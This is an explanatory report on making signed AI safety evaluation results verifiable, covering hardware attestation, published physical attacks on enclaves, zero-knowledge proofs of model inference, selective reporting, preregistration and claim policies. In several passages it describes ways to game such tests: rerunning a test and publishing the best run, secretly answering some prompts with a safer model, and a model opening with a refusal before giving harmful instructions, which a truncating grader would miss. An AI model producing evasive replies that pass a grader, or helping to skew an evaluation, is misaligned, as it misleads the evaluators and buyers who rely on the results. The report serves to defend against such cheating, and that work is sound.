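A host can also start, stop and rerun an enclave any number of times. If the model chooses its words partly at random, each run of the 500 prompts gives a slightly different count. The lowest of ten runs would typically be about 7, or 1.4%. A developer could publish only that run's attestation, and every field in it would be true. One fix is for the enclave to log the start of each run before it generates any replies, so that abandoned runs leave a trace. Fixing the random seed in advance would also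 work, as long as the developer can't try out seeds first.

The last weak point is the test code itself, because an enclave that runs a faulty grader will produce a valid attestation of a wrong number. NEAR AI's service had a corresponding failure between 6 and 8 November 2026, when an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code inside a protected machine, although the hardware worked as designed. Attestation had made the software open to inspection, but Teemoon's reviews, which had noted one of the flaws in August, missed the others that the attack needed.

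### Physical attacks on the hardware

Four published attacks use physical access to a machine to get past memory encryption in some widely used products: BadRAM (December 2024), Battering RAM (September 2025), and WireTap and TEE.fail (both October 2025). For those products, the attacks contradict the argument by Schnabl and colleagues that memory encryption keeps out attackers with physical access.

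| Attack | Affected products | Result | Vendor reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | An altered virtual machine passed attestation | AMD released firmware updates |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Researchers read SGX-protected memory and defeated AMD's attestation | Intel and AMD called physical attacks out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Researchers extracted an attestation key | Intel called such attacks out of scope |
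| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia's GPU attestation | Researchers extracted keys and forged reports | Intel and AMD called such attacks out of scope |

None of the four targeted AWS Nitro, though a Nitro customer already trusts AWS with both the hardware and the building.

The vendors' position is defensible when a cloud company looks after the machines and has no stake in the results. It fails when a developer tests its own model on its own servers, because the developer then has both physical access and a reason to cheat. An attestation report generally doesn't identify the building the machine is in. A verifier who relies on the hardware should therefore also ask for a signed statement from a data-centre operator, independent of the developer, confirming that the operator has custody of the chip.

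Some attestations signed before an attack became public still have value. A thief who extracts one chip's key can forge reports from that chip, but not from every chip of the same type. The hardware maker can revoke that chip's certificate from the date of the theft. But a physical attack may leave nothing for an outsider to detect, so a verifier can't assume that keys were safe until researchers published the method. If an old result came from a machine in the developer's possession, a cautious verifier would treat the attestation as no more than the developer's signature, and repeat the test if much depends on the result. Where a firmware update exists, as for BadRAM, the version number in the report shows whether the machine had it.

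### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine. The party that runs the model, called the prover, begins by publishing a commitment to the weights W. In a simple version this is C = H(W, s), where s is a long random secret. The prover can't later find different weights that fit C, and C reveals nothing useful about W. For each reply, the prover then proves a statement of this form:

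There are weights W and a secret s such that C = H(W, s) and F(W, x) = y.

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and F is an exact description of how the model computes y from x. The verifier sees C, x, y and the proof, but never W.

The method depends on checking a calculation with much less work than doing it requires. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, is an example. Suppose a prover claims that two n × n matrices A and B multiply to D, with all arithmetic modulo a prime p. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of n numbers, v, and compare A(Bv) with Dv, which takes about 3n². If D is wrong anywhere, the two results still match with probability at most 1/p. For n = 5,000, the check needs about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than the product, and with a 64-bit prime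 the chance of missing an error is about 1 in 10^19.

The verifier can't check the calculation directly because it isn't allowed to see the weights. Proof systems instead have the prover encode all the numbers in the calculation as polynomials and commit to them. The verifier then asks for the polynomials' values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at fewer than k points, so a prover who changed even one number will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer somewhere. Random masks stop the disclosed values from revealing the weights, which makes the proof "zero-knowledge". The prover derives the random points from a digest of everything it has already committed to, so it can't choose convenient points, and anyone can check the proof later without contacting it.

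The function F has to be exact, but ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a proof needs an integer version of the model with every rounding step fixed in advance. A provider has to either serve that version or accept that its proofs concern a slightly different model from the one its customers use.

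In 2024 South, Camuto and colleagues proposed combining cryptographic proofs over a whole test set into an attestation that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score. The computation required limited such schemes to small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, an earlier system for language models. On Llama-2-7B, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, which takes 2.4 seconds to check. The same paper proposes a method that needs much less computation, in which the prover commits to the model's internal values and reveals a sample of them. This method relies on an assumption about how distinguishable those values are, whereas zkLLM relies only on cryptographic assumptions.

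Proofs of training are further behind. According to Duddu and colleagues, one scheme needed 72 seconds to train and prove a single pass over about 260,000 records for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. They chose hardware for Laminator partly because such proofs are slow.

### FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare so that a provider could commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Its intended uses include catching a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model and detecting an attacker who tampers with outgoing text.

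The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model with the misleading leaderboard entry. Maverick has about 400 billion weights, of which it uses roughly 16 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
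| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |
| One-off commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment that a client downloads | 6.5 MB |

The limit of 16 million requests exists because the commitment can hide the weights for only a finite number of proofs. Solberg puts that number at 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

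At these speeds, proving 500 full-length requests would take about 78 minutes on one GPU and produce 9.4 GB of proofs. Checking a proof uses extra threads inefficiently, so a verifier with 24 threads and enough memory should check 24 proofs in parallel. Checking all 500 would then take about seven minutes instead of more than two hours. An overhead of 70 to 95 times is acceptable for a safety test run once per model, but far too high for every reply in a public service.

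### Which replies a proof covers

According to Solberg, whose system Sable competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next after a given text. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most services use.

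A strict check of a whole reply would therefore need one proof per token, or 150,000 proofs for 500 replies of 300 tokens. If each proof covered a full 1,024-token window, generating them all would take one GPU about 16 days, and storing them would take 2.8 terabytes. In practice, an evaluator would use the optional policy and should state this in the signed claim, because readers could otherwise take "proved" to mean more than the proof establishes.

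A truncated reply also passes proof verification. This could distort a safety test, because a model may open with a polite refusal and then give the harmful instructions anyway. If the evaluator keeps only the first sentence, the proof is still valid and a grader will count the reply as harmless. To prevent this, the statement being proved would have to include the model's end-of-reply marker, or the grader would have to reject any reply without one.

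FlashProve also proves an integer version of Maverick, made from a third party's 4-bit release. Solberg reports that its greedy token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At such rates, the two models' replies to the same prompt would often diverge within about 15 tokens. The replies might still be equally harmful or harmless, but the 2.4% figure should come from the version that the proof covers. Greedy decoding does prevent anyone from repeating the test until the count looks good, because a fixed model gives only one reply to each prompt.

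Sable covers more of what a service does by proving every token of a reply, the stopping rule, and sampling from a random seed that the server didn't choose. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens of inference by Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model than Maverick, in 92.5 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public GPU prices, a proof for that many tokens costs 6.4 cents, so 500 such proofs cost $32.

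Sable's proofs are large, at about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and the integer model's greedy token matches the 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, and a developer of a closed model would produce that many in 38 tests of 500 prompts. Sable is intended for open models and for auditors who can handle large files.

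*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to close the remaining gap by proving replies from an unmodified service, with its normal arithmetic and random sampling, while keeping the weights and system prompt secret. The results are preliminary. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the new method hides its secrets is incomplete.

### The paper, the formal model and the code

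FlashProve states its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It proves three properties: completeness (honest proofs pass), soundness (false statements fail except with negligible probability), and zero knowledge (the weights stay hidden).

Lean checks only the version of the protocol written in Lean. The paper's description and the programs people run are separate versions, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that all three agree. People have to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the team supplies a visual guide to help. If the Lean version omitted a condition, the theorem would still be correct, but it would be about a different protocol.

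The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, but the team proved that it accepts only the statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring, but an attacker would look for a case outside the tests. When a claim matters, the person checking it can wait for the Lean verifier.

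The prover has not been formally verified, but a sound verifier rejects false statements even if the prover is faulty. A faulty prover could still leak information about the weights, and the developer bears most of that risk.

Sable's design illustrates a kind of error that a proof system can miss. Proof systems calculate modulo a prime p, where numbers that differ by a multiple of p count as equal. Modulo 7, for example, 9 equals 2. An equation can therefore hold modulo p even when the real calculation is wrong, which a prover could exploit. Solberg rules this out by proving a bound on every intermediate number. Solberg also tested the verifier by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and by constructing targeted forgeries, and the verifier rejected them all. This evidence consists of proofs on paper and tests of code. Unlike FlashProve's protocol, Sable's is not machine-checked.

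Even with a faultless verifier, the proof shows only that a reply came from the weights behind commitment C. The evaluator's claim identifies a model by its digest d, so someone still has to establish that C and d belong to the same model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's files. FlashProve's commitment contains random secrets, so an outsider can't recompute it, and a party who has seen both the weights and the secrets would have to sign a statement linking C to d.

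### Signatures, hardware and proofs compared

| | Plain signature | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The evaluator made this statement | An approved program obtained this result from this model and benchmark | The committed model gives these replies, under the rules the proof covers |
| Whom or what the verifier trusts | The evaluator | The hardware maker, the approved list, the machine's custodian and the test code | The cryptography, the verifying program and the link between commitment and model |
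| Can it cover grading? | Only on the evaluator's word | Yes, if the grader runs in the enclave | Only if the proof includes the grader |
| Cost compared with a GPU run | Almost nothing extra | About 48 times in the 2025 prototype, perhaps 5 times on protected GPUs | 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, 41 to 50 times for Sable |

The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. All three methods can accurately report the result of a poor benchmark.

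Attestation on a protected GPU in an independent data centre is currently the best trade-off for the 2.4% result. It covers the whole test, including the count, and keeps the weights and prompts secret. The evaluator still needs to sign the result, because someone has to be accountable for the choice of benchmark and grader.

Proofs are most useful where the developer controls the hardware, and an evaluator can reduce the computation needed by requesting proofs for only a sample of replies. Suppose a provider's model would give harmful replies to 60 of 500 prompts, but the provider secretly answers 48 of those 60 with a safer model, reducing the count to 12. The evaluator first has the provider sign all 500 replies, then picks some at random and demands proofs that the committed model produced them. The chance of missing every substituted reply is about 4% with 30 proofs and about 0.5% with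 50. FlashProve could produce 50 proofs in about eight minutes on one GPU.

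## What the signed statement says

A cryptographic proof can establish that a model gave 500 particular replies, but the evaluator still has to describe them in words and numbers. A signature shows that nobody has changed this description since the evaluator signed it, but it doesn't show that the description is true or that readers will understand it as the evaluator intended.

The 2.4% claim could mislead a reader in four ways, even though every byte is as the evaluator wrote it:

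- It is false. The evaluator counted 60 harmful replies and wrote 12.
- It is true but leaves out a condition. The evaluator sent each prompt once, while a real attacker would try ten times.
- It is true of one run, but the evaluator ran the test ten times and published the lowest count.
- The signer and the reader understand a word differently. The evaluator counted a reply as harmful only if it gave complete instructions, and the reader assumes that partial instructions count too.

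Only the first of these four problems requires a false statement. The US law firm Cooley (2026) notes that anti-fraud and consumer protection law already punish misleading statements about AI, and that AI-specific laws now make companies publish far more detailed disclosures. A company whose safety disclosure contradicts what it tells investors may be liable under both kinds of law. A signature would make such a case easier to prove, because the company could not dispute the wording. It does much less about the other three problems, which an honest evaluator can cause by accident.

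### How many published claims outsiders can check

Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 tried to measure how well developers support the claims they publish. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs many models on the same benchmarks.

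| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the hardest to verify, but the ratings measure only the evidence for a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be correct. Mahule doesn't define the three ratings in the abstract or say whether a second person rated the same claims, and the boundary between "well supported" and the middle rating could easily depend on the rater.

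Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, which is almost exactly the range you would get if the 412 claims were independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a developer who supports one claim carefully probably supports the others too, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* used a stricter test on a smaller sample. The test was whether outsiders could validate a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims from 12 model developers, 21% passed. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the evaluation, and no access to what the evaluator had used. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, but both studies found that outsiders could not properly check most of the claims.

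### Missing conditions

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured the missing information on a much larger scale. Their system collects about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and shows what each report leaves out. As a minimum for repeating a test, they looked for two sampling settings, temperature and maximum reply length. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for a description of the testing software, the plan and the limits on the agent.

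Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. Developers left out more than outsiders did. In the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had published results, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published the settings in documents that the system did not collect, but a reader of the score would have had the same difficulty finding them.

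These omissions make disagreements hard to resolve. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had measured the same model with the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Chance alone could explain some of these differences, since the 5% threshold isn't adjusted for test size, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings.

Leaving out a condition, such as the number of replies sampled per prompt, can change what the 2.4% result means. If every prompt had the same 2.4% chance of producing a harmful reply each time, an attacker who tried a prompt ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 22%. If the same 12 prompts failed every time and the others never did, ten tries would still succeed for only 2.4% of prompts. The true ten-try rate is probably between these two figures, but it can't be determined from one reply per prompt.

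Evaluation Cards do not grade models or certify that they are safe. A blank on a card means "not reported", according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, and the system never fills it with an estimate. The same rules should apply to blanks in signed claims. An evaluator who excluded no prompts should write "none", because a blank would mean only that the evaluator did not report exclusions.

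### Choosing the best of many results

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta's special version of Maverick had ranked second. It found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and did not have to publish all the scores. It counted 27 private variants tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025.

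A measured score is partly luck. If N variants are equally good, and S₁ to S_N are their measured scores, then for N of 2 or more

E[max(S₁, …, S_N)] > E[S₁],

where E means the average over many repetitions. A developer who publishes only the highest score will therefore tend to overstate the model's quality.

To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

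Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said the 17-point gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their error ranges overlapped. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage, which was about 100 points in the original simulation. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that this number depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena's own simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, produced a gain of about 11 points. The main text of Singh and colleagues' paper now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives 100 points for ten.

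Arena is right that a developer who tests several variants and releases the best one has done nothing wrong, and that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive. But the programmer Simon Willison noted that Arena's initial response skipped the paper's most interesting point, that developers could submit dozens of models and keep the lower scores secret. Those scores would help outsiders judge how reliably a developer makes good models.

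Arena's defence also doesn't work for a signed evaluation result, because no new votes arrive after the evaluator signs it. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful replies is 4%, and a buyer accepts models that score 3% or less on 500 prompts. A developer who ran the test once would pass about 15% of the time. A developer who ran it ten times and published the best result would pass about 80% of the time, and every number in the published claim would still be correct.

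Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three. Arena planned a smaller change: if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Publishing every result is the better rule for evaluations that don't keep collecting votes, and the signed claim should include the number of runs.

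### Registering a test before it runs

An evaluator can also limit selection by preregistering the test, which means recording the plan before seeing any results. The plan names the model, the benchmark, the settings, the grader, the number of runs and the rules for excluding prompts. The evaluator gets a trusted timestamp on the plan's digest, runs the test, and includes the digest in the signed result. The plan can stay secret until the test is over. Readers can then compare it with the result.

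*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, requires a model report to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. This makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result by changing the threshold afterwards.

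Preregistration takes time, and some decisions are hard to make in advance. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers in other fields report more stress and longer projects but generally still recommend it. Safety evaluators can't fully specify elicitation, the work of finding prompts and tools that bring out what a model can do, before trying the model. For a similar problem, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* suggests that researchers fix the question and metrics before training a model, then register the remaining details after training but before opening the test data. A safety evaluator could likewise register the benchmark first, develop its methods on practice prompts, and register those methods before running the 500 benchmark prompts.

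A registered plan doesn't stop someone from running the test in secret first, or from registering ten plans and completing one. A public register that lists every plan would expose unfinished ones. Secret trials are harder to prevent. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes one solution. Researchers registered their protocol on 25 March 2026 and committed to run it on certain models released after that date, so they could not have tried those models beforehand. They treated the first such model, Grok 4.20, as the confirming test and five later ones as follow-ups. This works for outside evaluators but not for developers, who have a model long before they release it.

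Almost nobody preregisters AI evaluations yet. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for doing so, and Evaluation Cards include a field for a link to the preregistered plan. Reuel and colleagues found that field empty for all 635 benchmarks they covered.

### Whether a transcript is complete

Publishing the full transcript of a test would let readers recount the harmful replies. But Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders can't confirm that a transcript is complete, or that the model in it is the one they are using. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes three steps:

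1. The developer includes a digest in the name of each deployed version, and runs the model in a way that gives the same reply to the same input every time, so that others can repeat the test.
2. A trusted execution environment records the test behind the system card (the developer's safety report) with complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The developer places an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow, with a schedule for its release fixed in advance. The release might come when public models are already more capable on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders can then check the digest and the transcript.

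Until the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model had produced particular replies.

The second step solves most of the problem for a single run. If the environment commits to the list of 500 prompts before it starts, readers can check that the transcript has exactly one reply for each. The commitment doesn't reveal other runs the developer kept private unless the environment also logs every start. The third step may come too late to influence a decision about the model, but a developer who knows outsiders will eventually check the transcript has a reason not to falsify it. The escrow agent would also hold a very valuable file, and Tang's short proposal does not address this.

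### Words defined outside the signed text

Verifiable Credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format for signed statements, use short field names to keep documents compact. A separate file, called a context, links each short name to a full identifier, and the credential includes the context's web address. This lets many organisations share a vocabulary, but it puts part of the credential's meaning outside the document.

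If the signature covers only the text of the credential, whoever controls the context can later change what a field name means without invalidating the signature. Some signing methods avoid this by replacing the short field names with full identifiers before computing the digest. But someone can then change the short names and the context together so that the full identifiers stay the same. The signature would still verify, but a program that reads the short names directly would get the wrong values.

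W3C says an application should accept only contexts it already knows. W3C publishes a digest of the basic context, and an issuer can include digests of other files in a credential. An evaluator should include a digest of every vocabulary that a claim uses, and verifiers should keep their own copies instead of downloading the files each time.

The digest should also cover the definition that people read. Suppose "harmful reply" links to a web page with the grading rules, and the benchmark's maintainers later rewrite the page so that partial instructions also count. The signed 12 stays the same, but a new reader will think it includes replies with partial instructions. A digest of the original rules in the claim would let the reader detect the change.

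Broad labels cause the most trouble. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, point out that one system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, and propose machine-readable risk statements with shared, versioned fields. A field such as "risk: low" should therefore specify which rules, and which version of them, the rating is based on. A claim that gives the measured rate is safer still.

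Benchmark names can be just as vague. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. That score is the accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as published by a particular company. They record five levels: the benchmark family, the collection it appears in, the benchmark, the part of it and the metric.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

An evaluator that works inside a developer's company usually agrees to limits on what it can publish, so the developer may have chosen to keep some conditions out of the signed statement. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

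OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better than a veto, but a redaction can remove the condition a reader most needs, and a delay can leave readers relying on an older and more favourable result. A good report therefore tells readers what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

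METR took a similar approach when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and it tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on unpublished evidence. It also named the version it had reviewed and promised a further review if later changes to the public version affected its opinions.

Redacting even one word of a signed statement makes the signature invalid. The evaluator could sign a full version and a public version separately, but readers could not see where they differed. A better method is to sign a list of digests, one for each passage, with a random value added to each passage before hashing, as for a secret system prompt. Some digital identity documents use this method to hide personal details. The developer can then remove a passage's text but leave its digest, so readers can verify everything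 else and see where the gaps are.

### Should outside evaluators have to sign?

One reason to require an evaluator's signature is that developers may misrepresent how well their systems perform. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition may tempt developers to do this and that outsiders' limited access makes it easier. Outside checks are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results reported by only one party. A signature from the evaluator would stop a developer from quietly editing an outside result or attributing its own to someone else. It would also give each evaluator a public record that later tests could confirm or contradict.

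The main objection is that a signature can make weak evidence look settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure this risk. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could assess the evaluators' judgement themselves. Perfect openness isn't possible; for example, METR published its methods for one investigation but not its prompts or code.

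Requiring a signature before a model can be released could also have bad side effects. There are few qualified evaluators, and they depend on developers for access. Developers will look for the most agreeable evaluator. Fear of legal liability could lead careful evaluators to sign only trivial statements. An evaluator might also have to vouch for training it never saw.

The best compromise is to require whoever made the measurement to sign it. If a developer cites an outside result, the outside evaluator should sign it. Developers can still publish their own results under their own signature, and readers can give those results less weight. For the most serious risks, a regulator could also require at least one outside evaluation, provided that it chooses or approves the evaluator. Each signature should cover only what the signer saw, and the claim should state who paid for the work and who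 could change the report.

### The 2.4% claim in full

Official guidance increasingly treats such detail as part of the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes elicitation experiments in test design. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with fields for test size, grader type and date.

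The table applies these ideas to the example. Its details are invented, like the result itself.

| Field | Content of the signed claim | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System | Digest of the configuration manifest | Applying the result to a different model or set-up |
| Benchmark | Name, version v and digest of the prompts | Comparing it with a score from another version |
| Scope | English text, one message and one reply | Assuming that it covers long conversations |
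| Attempts | One reply per prompt; one full run started and one reported | Suspecting a choice among runs, or ignoring persistent attackers |
| Elicitation effort | Five days on 50 practice prompts; no fine-tuning | Mistaking a light effort for a determined attack |
| Grader | Two people read all 500 replies; digest of the grading rules | Assuming a different meaning of "harmful" |
| Result | 12 of 500, or 2.4% | Relying on a percentage with no count |
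| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 4.1% | Treating 2.4% as exact |
| Exclusions | None | Overlooking prompts that the evaluator dropped |
| Plan | Digest, with a timestamp from before the run | Missing a change in the rules after the results |
| Dates | Run 26 to 28 October 2026; signed 2 November | Mistaking the signing date for the test date |
| Independence | Developer paid and could redact trade secrets | Assuming that the evaluator had a free hand |
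| Withheld | Text of the prompts; nothing else | Taking the public version for the full record |
| Not claimed | That the model is safe, or that the rate holds for other languages, compressed copies or stronger attacks | Turning a test result into a general approval |

Excluding prompts can change a result substantially. Suppose the benchmark had 520 prompts and the evaluator dropped 20 because the service returned an error. The rate of harmful replies across all 520 would be 2.3% if none of the dropped prompts would have produced one, and 6.2% (32 out of 520) if all of them would have. An evaluator who reports the 20 missing prompts lets readers work out this range.

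The grader needs the same care because harmful replies are rare. Suppose a model graded the replies, and people rechecked 100 of the 488 it had passed as harmless. If the model had missed 12 harmful replies, which would double the true count, the people rechecking would find none about 6% of the time. For a test of this size, having people read every reply is simpler.

The uncertainty comes from the Wilson method, which works better for small percentages than simply adding and subtracting a margin of error. With p = 12/500, n = 500 and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

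[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

or 1.38% and 4.15%. The simpler method gives 1.1% to 3.7%, which makes the upper end look safer than it is. The interval covers only the luck of which prompts were in the test and how the model happened to reply. It assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of the kind the reader cares about, and it doesn't allow for grading errors or for runs that nobody reported.

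Stanford HAI, a research institute, advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence links the two. If the buyer wants assurance that the true rate is at most 3%, this test does not provide it, because the interval extends to 4.1%. At the same measured rate of 2.4%, the evaluator would need about 3,100 prompts to lower the interval's upper end to 3%.

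## How software and people act on a verified claim

A verifier often needs more than one claim to make a decision. Before loading the model in the 2.4% example, a company might want the developer's signed list of files, the evaluator's result, and a recent statement that the result is still current. A policy is the rule for deciding from these claims whether to accept or refuse the model. People and AI agents may also read the claims, or a summary of them, and can misunderstand them even after every automatic check passes.

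### From several claims to one decision

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for protecting software while people build and release it. A guest article published by SLSA (2025) works through a policy for an open-source package, using realistic but made-up claims in the in-toto format. One claim covers the source code, one the build and one the release. For each, the policy specifies whose keys must sign, which type the claim must have and, for two of the three, what a particular field must contain. The policy also requires that the build start from the version of the code named in the first claim and that the release contain the file the build produced.

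The checking program first confirms that the policy has not expired. It then checks each claim's signatures, inputs and outputs, type and fields. If any check fails, the overall result is "FAILED".

Without the connections, three genuine claims about three different packages could pass together. A policy for the 2.4% example therefore has to compare subjects across claims. It could accept the model if all of these hold:

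- The developer's signed manifest matches the files, whose root digest is d.
- An evaluator on the verifier's list has signed a final result for d, with a rate of at most 3%.
- The same evaluator has signed a statement in the last seven days that lists this result as current.

After a successful check, the program in SLSA's example signs a summary with the time, the outcome, and digests of the policy, the claims and the package. Users can verify this summary instead of repeating the program's checks, and they reject it if it is older than a set limit, such as 24 hours. The summary's age adds to the age of the claims behind it. If the program accepts a seven-day-old statement from the evaluator and users accept a day-old summary, they can miss a correction for up to eight days.

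Under SLSA, different checking programs should also reach the same conclusion from the same policy and claims. But Docker's *GHSA-pmwq-pjrm-6p5r* reports that the Go and Python versions of in-toto used different symbols for "any character except these" in file patterns, so the same policy could mean different things in each. As with parsers that read the same input differently, using one implementation throughout is safest.

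### Missing results

The specification from in-toto recommends that policies follow the monotonic principle, under which ignoring a claim, or a field in a claim, must never turn a refusal into an acceptance. Let P(S) be 1 if the policy accepts a model on the basis of a set of claims S, and 0 if it refuses. The policy is monotonic if

P(S) ≤ P(T) whenever S is a subset of T.

In the specification's example, a policy should refuse software unless a "no vulnerabilities" claim exists, rather than refuse it because a "has vulnerabilities" claim exists.

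Suppose evaluator A reports a rate of 2.4%, and evaluator B runs a harder test and reports 6%. A distributor who wants the model accepted could withhold B's result. The outcome depends on the rule:

| Rule | Both results present | B's result missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if any result is above 3% | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Accept if either evaluator reports at most 3% | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
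| Accept only if both report at most 3% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The first rule breaks the principle and accepts a model that nobody has tested. The second follows the principle, but B's result never affects the decision. The verifier in the running example has used this second rule so far, and the rule is adequate only if one favourable result is enough. The third rule takes both results into account, and nobody gains by hiding one. But either evaluator can block the model by not testing it, and a distributor can block it by losing a file. The monotonic principle protects against wrongful acceptance but leads to more wrongful refusals.

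### Signed warnings that someone removes

A warning is harder to handle. Suppose a researcher signs a statement that the model's safeguards fail in long conversations. If the policy refuses any model with a warning, someone can get the model accepted by deleting the warning. A strictly monotonic policy prevents this because removing a claim never turns a refusal into an acceptance. But such a policy can't refuse a model because of a warning, since deleting the warning would then reverse the refusal.

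The solution is to make the absence of warnings a signed claim. Each day, a public register could sign a statement that it has no open warnings about digest d, and the policy could require a recent statement. The register would stop signing when it received a credible warning. An attacker would then gain nothing by deleting the warning, but could still replay the last clean statement until it expired (a freeze attack). The register would also need a way to dismiss unfounded warnings, since otherwise anyone could block a competitor's model.

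GitHub's *Managing the lifecycle of artifact attestations* advises publishers to delete signed claims about software that people should no longer trust, because users who require such a claim may be unable to use the software once it is deleted.

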